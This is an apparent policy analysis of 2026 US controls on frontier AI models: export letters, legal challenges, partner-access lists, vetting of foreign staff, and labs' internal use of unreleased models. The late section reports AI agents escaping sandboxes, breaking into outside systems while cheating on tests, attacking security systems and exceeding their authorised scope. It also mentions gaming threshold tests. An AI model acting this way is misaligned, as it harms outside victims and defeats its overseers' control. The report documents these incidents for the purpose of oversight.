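The export regulations do not apply to software that its maker has distributed widely to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this exception, in Section 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic. But Anthropic had never distributed Fable 5 in the usual sense, because anyone could use the model but not download it.

Still, the exception is awkward for the government, which can control chat users only by saying that Anthropic releases Fable 5 when it lets people talk to it. Anthropic had let almost anyone do that since 9 June, and a release to the whole public looks a lot like publication. If talking to the model isn't a release, the deemed-export rule doesn't apply and Anthropic doesn't need the exception. None of this helps Anthropic with Mythos 5, which it kept from the general public.

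A free-speech claim would be strongest for the models' answers. Like the source code in *Bernstein*, the encryption case, the answers are text that people read, and American readers have some constitutional right to receive information. Lutnick's letter also set no time limit and did not provide for prompt court review. Those were two of the defects that led the *Bernstein* court to strike down the encryption rules, in an opinion it later withdrew.

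The government would reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers and was not concerned with what anyone said. That argument is more convincing for attack code than for the legal drafting, homework and small talk that stopped the same evening.

### Legion's lawsuit and the limits of court review

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working in Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI. When asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve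 the matter quickly.

The plaintiff in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* argued in its complaint that the letter exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects. The second argument was unlikely to succeed because Lutnick had relied on export law, not sanctions law.

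Legion had good reason to focus on the statute's limits. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts export-control decisions from that review and from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. Judge Rita Lin later set aside one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic partly because it was arbitrary, but a company challenging an export letter probably can't use that ground.

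Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an official has exceeded his authority under the statute. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded his powers under an earlier export law in a penalty case. But a challenger generally has to show a plain violation. Lutnick's reading of "release" was strained but may not have been plainly unlawful, and a court would have been reluctant to second-guess him about Chinese military intelligence. Legion might well have lost even with the better reading of the regulations.

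*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its case after the department lifted the controls, so no judge ruled on it. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she was right that the dismissal left the legal question open. The government can send a similar letter and withdraw it before a court rules.

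### Anthropic's foreign employees

Restrictions on frontier models usually exempt the developer's own staff. Lutnick's letter exempted only employees who were American citizens or permanent residents, so Anthropic's other employees lost access to models that some of them may have helped build.

Barring Anthropic's foreign staff did little about the danger Sacks described. A jailbreak matters because it gives outsiders capabilities that the safeguards are supposed to block, and an engineer with proper access to Mythos 5 doesn't need one. Rozenshtein also warned that the ban might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let the foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, the model that needed fixing.

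Before the June executive order, administration officials had considered a broader ban that would have barred foreign employees at all US laboratories from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Companies objected, and the order did not include the ban.

They had a lot to lose. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited by Just Security. That figure overstates how many a ban would exclude, since it includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and some Americans who studied overseas. Another survey found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of the researchers educated there now worked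 at American institutions. China is also the country recruiting hardest to get them back, so a ban meant to keep American methods from China could send it researchers who know those methods.

An employee who tests an unreleased model for help with biological or cyber weapons may still receive answers that are controlled technology, even if the model isn't controlled. Other industries manage this risk with a "technology control plan", which sets out written procedures for who may see what. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt these plans and that the government publish rules for vetting the people they cover. Organizations with such plans usually log who opens which file. An AI laboratory would have to log prompts and answers instead, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

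The vetting would depend on what an employee could reach:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about their ties to certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests or contact with officials.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would get scrutiny similar to that for a government security clearance, and it would continue while they held the job.

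Some jobs would still require a licence for each person. The existing exceptions for nationals of partner countries don't cover Chinese citizens, and the separate rules on military technology set a policy of denying them licences. Laboratories might have to exclude Chinese staff from certain weapons tests, but not from work with models in general.

This would be fairer than Lutnick's letter, because an employee could know the rules in advance and a Canadian would not be treated the same as a Chinese spy. It would also cover Americans, whom a nationality rule ignores even though they could steal the weights just as easily. But a test based on contacts can indirectly become a test of nationality. Someone who grew up in Shanghai probably has parents there, visits them and phones them every week. Published rules would need to specify how much such contact counts, or cautious companies may stop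 hiring such people.

Employees would also need a way to respond to what investigators say about them. California law gives workers the right to a copy of certain background reports, and a counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override parts of the state law for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make it easier to catch spies, but mistakes would be harder to correct because an engineer could lose access to the models, and in effect the job, over a report that neither the engineer nor the employer had read.

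## Officials decide which customers get new models (June–October 2026)

While Anthropic's two models were offline in June, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, which both the company and the administration considered about as capable as Mythos. Officials asked OpenAI to release it first to a short list of customers, and OpenAI agreed. By mid-July the White House was reportedly deciding who got early access to both companies' models. In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish the text.

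### About twenty customers for GPT-5.6

The Information broke the story on 25 June, in Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. (That spring the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, but customers were already using that model.)

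A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that officials also wanted to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. Neither reason helps much in deciding which customers should go first, and Kundu found it unclear what made a customer eligible.

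Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI had already described its limited release to senior officials, but Lutnick warned it not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that AI companies were by then unsure who was in charge, because the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its release but the Commerce Department had sent the letter to Anthropic.

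OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 organisations on 26 June. It did not reveal their names or what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, in a statement reproduced in Android Authority's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. But Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer", and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, also writes that the government approved each name. Altman's memo is probably the best evidence, since he had negotiated the arrangement and his staff would have to work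 under it. It is less clear which official made the final decision on each name. Lutnick was closely involved, but the approvals may have come from the White House offices that made the request.

On the same day, the government let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, about five times as many as could use the other model. That difference is odd if the two models were equally dangerous. However, Anthropic already had a list of vetted partners to start from, which may fully explain it.

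The limits on the preview also applied to Terra and Luna, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI claimed that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. The lower price seems a weak reason to vet every Terra customer, although it would let an attacker with a fixed budget make more attempts.

OpenAI complied, but said in a statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. Altman posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch that day.

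### A green light that officials denied giving

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, then examined GPT-5.6 further. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in which OpenAI made many changes, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later.

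A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quotes a White House official who disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing was voluntary.

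The official was right that no permission was required, since the June order disclaims any licensing power. The official's claim that nobody gave permission is harder to accept, because OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Perhaps officials told OpenAI only that they had no further objections. That would have the same effect as permission, because OpenAI had decided not to launch if officials objected.

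### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 17 July 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, often including their large business customers. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

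That denial doesn't quite address the report. CNBC's sources were describing the list of who gets the model before its release, and a government could decide who is on that list while leaving the release date to the company.

The new arrangement was reportedly part of Gold Eagle, a programme launched that week. Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for to coordinate fixes for software flaws. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's source said the programme would create a central government body with authority over partners, and companies would need government approval before bringing anyone into a launch. If so, the programme went well beyond the order, which gave the clearinghouse no authority over access and had developers "collaborate" with officials in choosing partners.

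Later reports add little confirmation of CNBC's account, which relies on two unnamed people. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) states that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require" approval, while Quartz describes the administration as still moving to take control. Both rely on CNBC. CNBC's account is fairly credible because it fits what had happened with GPT-5.6 three weeks earlier, but it doesn't establish that officials approved every later list.

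### What outsiders know of the framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the administration did not plan to release it.

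Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the companies promised.

What follows comes from people who spoke to reporters.

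The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The national security condition sounds broader than the threshold in the June order, which concerns only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen might therefore fall under the framework without being a "covered frontier model" under the order. Only someone with the framework's text could confirm this.

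Under the order, developers may give officials a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Press accounts of the framework describe a review before "release" without specifying which release. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives them a better idea of what customers will receive, including the safeguards, but they may find a problem only when the developer has a launch date and customers waiting.

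Several officials share the review, and no single agency runs it. After Lutnick's call to Altman, companies might have preferred a single office to make the final decision.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict the oldest exemption, the one for developers' staff, at least for a month. The limit could also apply only to the copies that officials are testing.

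*Trusted partners.* Axios could not establish who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and in October, when Conner reviewed the open questions. No text or official summary appears to have been published by December. That month, a White House statement set dates for a different arrangement, an accord on AI companies' internal controls and outside auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

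### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He says officials now set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. His think tank is on the left. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan he expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The three seldom agree about regulation but do here, though all were working from the same few news reports.

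The best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI changed its plan. Altman said the company had meant to launch openly on 26 June but held off because the government asked it to. It then waited for what it called a green light. That fits Conner's definition of de facto licensing, since no law required OpenAI to wait.

Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what the government did to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Lawyers at HSF Kramer similarly warned that the threat of sudden export controls made staying out of the voluntary review risky, and suggested that a company in Anthropic's position might do better to cooperate than to sue. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

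The length of the delay doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days later than OpenAI had planned, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and a full 30-day review could last longer than a shutdown like Anthropic's. The shutdown was worse in other ways. It took away a product that customers were already using and carried the threat of criminal penalties, and when the letter arrived, nobody at Anthropic could know how long the shutdown would last.

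The classified threshold adds to the pressure. Suppose a developer in September has a closed model that might be good enough at hacking to count. It can't look up the threshold, so it can either ask officials or launch without knowing whether the model meets it. Asking is safer, so officials will probably see some models that fall below the threshold. The FAI post questioned whether even the administration knew, in June, what safeguards would satisfy it.

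Early access is also worth money, and companies wanted to become trusted partners to use new models before their competitors. That gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls the list, since a developer outside the process might have trouble selling to those companies first.

However, a developer that ignored a request to wait would break no law unless the Commerce Department invoked its export powers again, and its use of them in June was legally doubtful. Some cooperation would also have happened without any threat. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test models since 2024, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public on its own initiative.

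A good counterexample would be a company that launched a closed model as capable as Mythos 5 without showing it to officials and faced no consequences. No such case was publicly known by October. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because outsiders don't know what the threshold is or which models officials reviewed, and a company that skipped the review would have little reason to disclose it.

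The arrangement also lacks the security of an ordinary licence, which comes from an office with the power to issue it and which the holder can usually rely on until it expires or is revoked under known rules. Anthropic had no such protection when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, although officials had not objected to the planned release, according to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder.

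So "de facto licensing" describes GPT-5.6's release well, and probably the release of other closed models at that level. It doesn't describe the treatment of weaker models, or of open ones, which the framework leaves out. Whether the term still applied after August depends on how officials used a document the public can't read.

### One party's committee as a trusted partner

In Conner's example, with no public rules and no published list, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans would campaign with a better model, and the Democrats might never find out why, or even that it had happened.

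He offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either committee was on a list. But an official could admit a party committee on respectable grounds. Trusted partners are supposed to strengthen cybersecurity, and political parties have good reason to want that, since Russian intelligence officers broke into the Democratic committee's computers before the 2016 election. The committee could then use the same general-purpose model to write advertisements and work out which voters to send them to, unless the terms of access forbade it and somebody checked.

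The size of the advantage depends on how long early access lasts. GPT-5.6's preview lasted less than two weeks, which would hardly matter in March but might in late October. The order sets no deadline for releasing a model to everyone, so a preview could last for most of a campaign.

By the same reasoning, Conner argues, a president could hold up one company's model while letting through a rival's in which his family had invested. Conner also worries that officials might privately demand changes to what a model says about politics in return for its release.

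Publishing the list would remove much of the danger, because the excluded committee could then complain or sue for political discrimination. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to give all political parties access to strategic AI advice would go further.

Conner wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to hold back models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

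### The case for secrecy

The administration has explained little of this in public. The June order lets officials classify the process for measuring a model's hacking ability, and there are sensible reasons to do that. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from the tests which kinds of attack American officials consider most dangerous.

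In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models amid growing worry that such models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described by Gizmodo. CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, was therefore unlikely to publish its findings.

A list of partners is a harder case, because it would show attackers which companies have the strongest tools and whom to hack to get them. Anthropic still named eleven of its outside partners in April, so it evidently did not consider that risk decisive.

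These arguments don't apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from learning how long a review may take, which office runs it, what an applicant must do to become a partner, or whether rejected applicants are told why. Officials could publish all of that and keep the tests classified, as they did with the encryption rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected mainly to the text being kept from the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put civilians in charge of oversight, told Nolan that oversight did not belong "buried inside the national security apparatus". The AI Now Institute has pointed to omissions in the leaked terms, including many of the central concerns about AI safety.

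### Smaller developers

Officials presented the framework to only a handful of companies in August, according to Nolan's source. Smaller developers worried that the largest ones were helping to write rules for everybody. Those that publish their models' weights also didn't know whether they could submit a model at all.

Companies that publish their models' weights are left out of the review, so they don't have to wait 30 days or send engineers to Washington and can catch up with the leaders a little faster. But being left out may also lose them customers. If only closed models can go through the review, a bank's security department may prefer a model that officials have examined and treat an open one as riskier, even when nobody has found anything wrong with it. This can happen even if the administration never calls the closed models approved.

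Which effect is larger probably depends on the buyer. A start-up that wants a cheap model to run on its own computers won't care much about a government review. Banks, hospitals and defence contractors might, and they have large budgets.

A small developer of closed models could have a harder time than either. If it reached the threshold, it would face the same review as OpenAI, but without experts who can spend weeks in Washington or a chief executive who can call the Commerce Secretary. It might also have only one product to sell while it waited.

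Companies that build on other people's models had similar worries. A start-up making software with GPT-5.6 had to wait for the public release, while any competitor among the 20 chosen organisations could begin on 26 June. The two-week delay was a small handicap, but it would become a serious one if the same organisations got every new model first. A young company would find it hard to join them because nobody has published the criteria for selection.

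### Allied governments and foreign companies

The FAI post described GPT-5.6's first users as a small set of US companies, which would mean that no allied firms were included. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. The article said that shared values and security interests no longer entitled a country to favourable treatment, and that the White House wanted to know how a partner would help the United States win the AI race.

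The block on foreign customers applied only to versions with fewer safeguards and to the weeks before a public release. These customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July and could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July. Defenders most want a model before its public release, because attackers don't have it yet, so a French utility that has to wait for the launch gets no head start.

Allies also have less information than they did in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule offended many governments by sorting them into groups, but Poland could read that it was outside the favoured group, see how this limited its access to chips, and negotiate. Under the framework, outsiders have no list to dispute. Conner says it is still an open question whether a participating developer may share its model with a foreign government at all. If it may not, a developer that had promised an allied agency early access would have to break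 that promise or stay out of the review.

Foreign leaders had already begun to discuss relying less on American companies. This idea, known as "tech sovereignty", was a prominent topic at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the leaders knew they could not ignore the world's best models, and nobody in Europe could produce a substitute for Mythos in a few months.

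HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and prepare for losing a model they depend on. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could shut out only foreign users if the government sent another letter. That would also make such a letter politically easier for the government to send, since the people who lost access would mostly be foreigners, who can't vote in the United States.

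## Developers' own use of models that outsiders cannot reach (July–October 2026)

In the summer of 2026, officials were deciding which customers could have new models, but hardly any of their limits applied to the developers themselves. Lutnick's June letter, which shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, was an exception. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were handing much of their research to agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

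### How much of the research the models do

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. "Leads" refers to work at a level Anthropic labels AL4, which people still supervise. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate will be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution.

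Claude's share of the code is much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of this code had become the bottleneck. A model can therefore write most of a company's code while the speed of the company's research still depends on people.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by 6 September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

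eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. But competitors and universities without the unreleased model can't get even this help, which is one source of the exclusive advantage that Davidson and colleagues warned about.

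### Astra's access tiers

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's own risk scale, one above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

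OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to members of Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two levels for approved defenders. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards that OpenAI expected to obstruct some legitimate work at first. Early access was worth money to OpenAI as well as to the testers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was courting customers for defensive security and saw those sales as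 a critical revenue stream.

OpenAI's staff did not need to be on any of these lists, but from 7 August they could run Astra only in research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

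These percentages imply that the total number of chips in use fell by roughly 2 per cent. If Astra had 100 chips before the limits, it lost 59 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was a rise of 17.2 per cent, so the other models must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to about 384. The restriction slowed work on the dangerous model but barely reduced the amount of training, because researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of slowing AI should consider where the spare computing power goes.

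The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. Cancelling the release protected customers from a model that might exceed its instructions, but people and systems inside OpenAI could still be exposed to it.

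Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to act as its developers intend. In a test where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when they share a name.

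### Agents that broke into outside systems

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Around 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR's August report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that they were apparently trying to cheat on the test.

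In similar cases at Anthropic, models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest tests were in April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic had used only internally.

The public disclosures came at different speeds:

- Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July.
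- Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, more than three months after the earliest tests. Reuters reported a fourth in September.
- By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. It paused training of its latest models within hours, according to the Associated Press.

Each company may have privately warned the victims or the government before these dates. But in the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it, and a company that can take a week to notice an attack by its own agents cannot give much warning.

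ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions an attack on an Australian government website. In November, California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", though the number depends on what he counts as an incident.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers were using a safer version than the one OpenAI ran in its laboratory. Testers often need a model without its safeguards, but then the sealed environment has to work, because little else may stop the model.

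The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders who have no access to it. They don't show that agents doing ordinary office work would attack a stranger's computers, because OpenAI's agents were in a test that told them to develop attacks, and Anthropic's were also in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the attack and the company's early findings about Astra to the growing risks of more capable AI, including during internal development.

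Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model reached the final version that outside testers usually see. A review just before release would probably have missed the problem. The White House's August framework has the same weakness if officials mostly receive models that are nearly ready to launch.

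### The case for using unreleased models

OpenAI argues that a system able to do AI research can also do safety research. Such a system might find ways to keep stronger models under control, help secure critical infrastructure, or defend people against other agents. If the company stopped using such systems internally, it would lose this help while its competitors kept theirs.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. The three investigators had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Safety researchers probably need good models to study what thousands of agents have done, but in August they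 could not yet rely on the models' analysis.

It is harder to tell how much of the internal use is safety work. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into stages such as building code, running experiments and analysing results, but each stage could serve safety or make the next model more powerful, and the same agent may do both. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

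A developer could keep most of the benefit by using an unreleased model for contained safety tests and an older one for everyday research. OpenAI partly did this with Astra in August, though it aimed to continue the research rather than do more safety work.

### Controls, committees and dismissed staff

OpenAI's strongest internal check was to stop work. On 20 July, when it discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service its training depended on. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

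OpenAI also runs monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. These measures slowed the company down and went beyond what the law required. However, OpenAI both set the standard for restarting and judged when it had met it.

In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That authority helps protect customers, but it could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. To prevent it, a committee would have needed the power to approve risky tests and internal uses, and would have had to learn about them in time.

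Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong, but speaking up can be risky. By October OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared the company would search their phones.

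Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three people shared. OpenAI has to stop employees from leaking secrets that competitors and foreign spies would want, but rules against leaks can also stop a safety researcher from telling an evaluator about a failed monitor. If staff think their colleagues were dismissed for sharing that kind of information, they may keep quiet even if they are wrong about the reason.

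### METR gets desks at Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people Reuters interviewed for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

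Anthropic announced the result on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people from METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic designs its models.

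METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. This right matters because the facts a company considers most secret, such as how it trained a model, may also be the best evidence of danger.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for the evaluation work, and Accenture also sells services jointly with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they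 assess. The objection seems right for Accenture, since a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more to it than the evaluation work.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners also see confidential information, but they work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

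METR had already shown why access to private documents is useful. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

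Anthropic's public wording was defensible, particularly since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, readers of the public report couldn't have known how close the figure was to two. METR could tell them this, but Brinsa complains that readers got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Their assignments differ a good deal:

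| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
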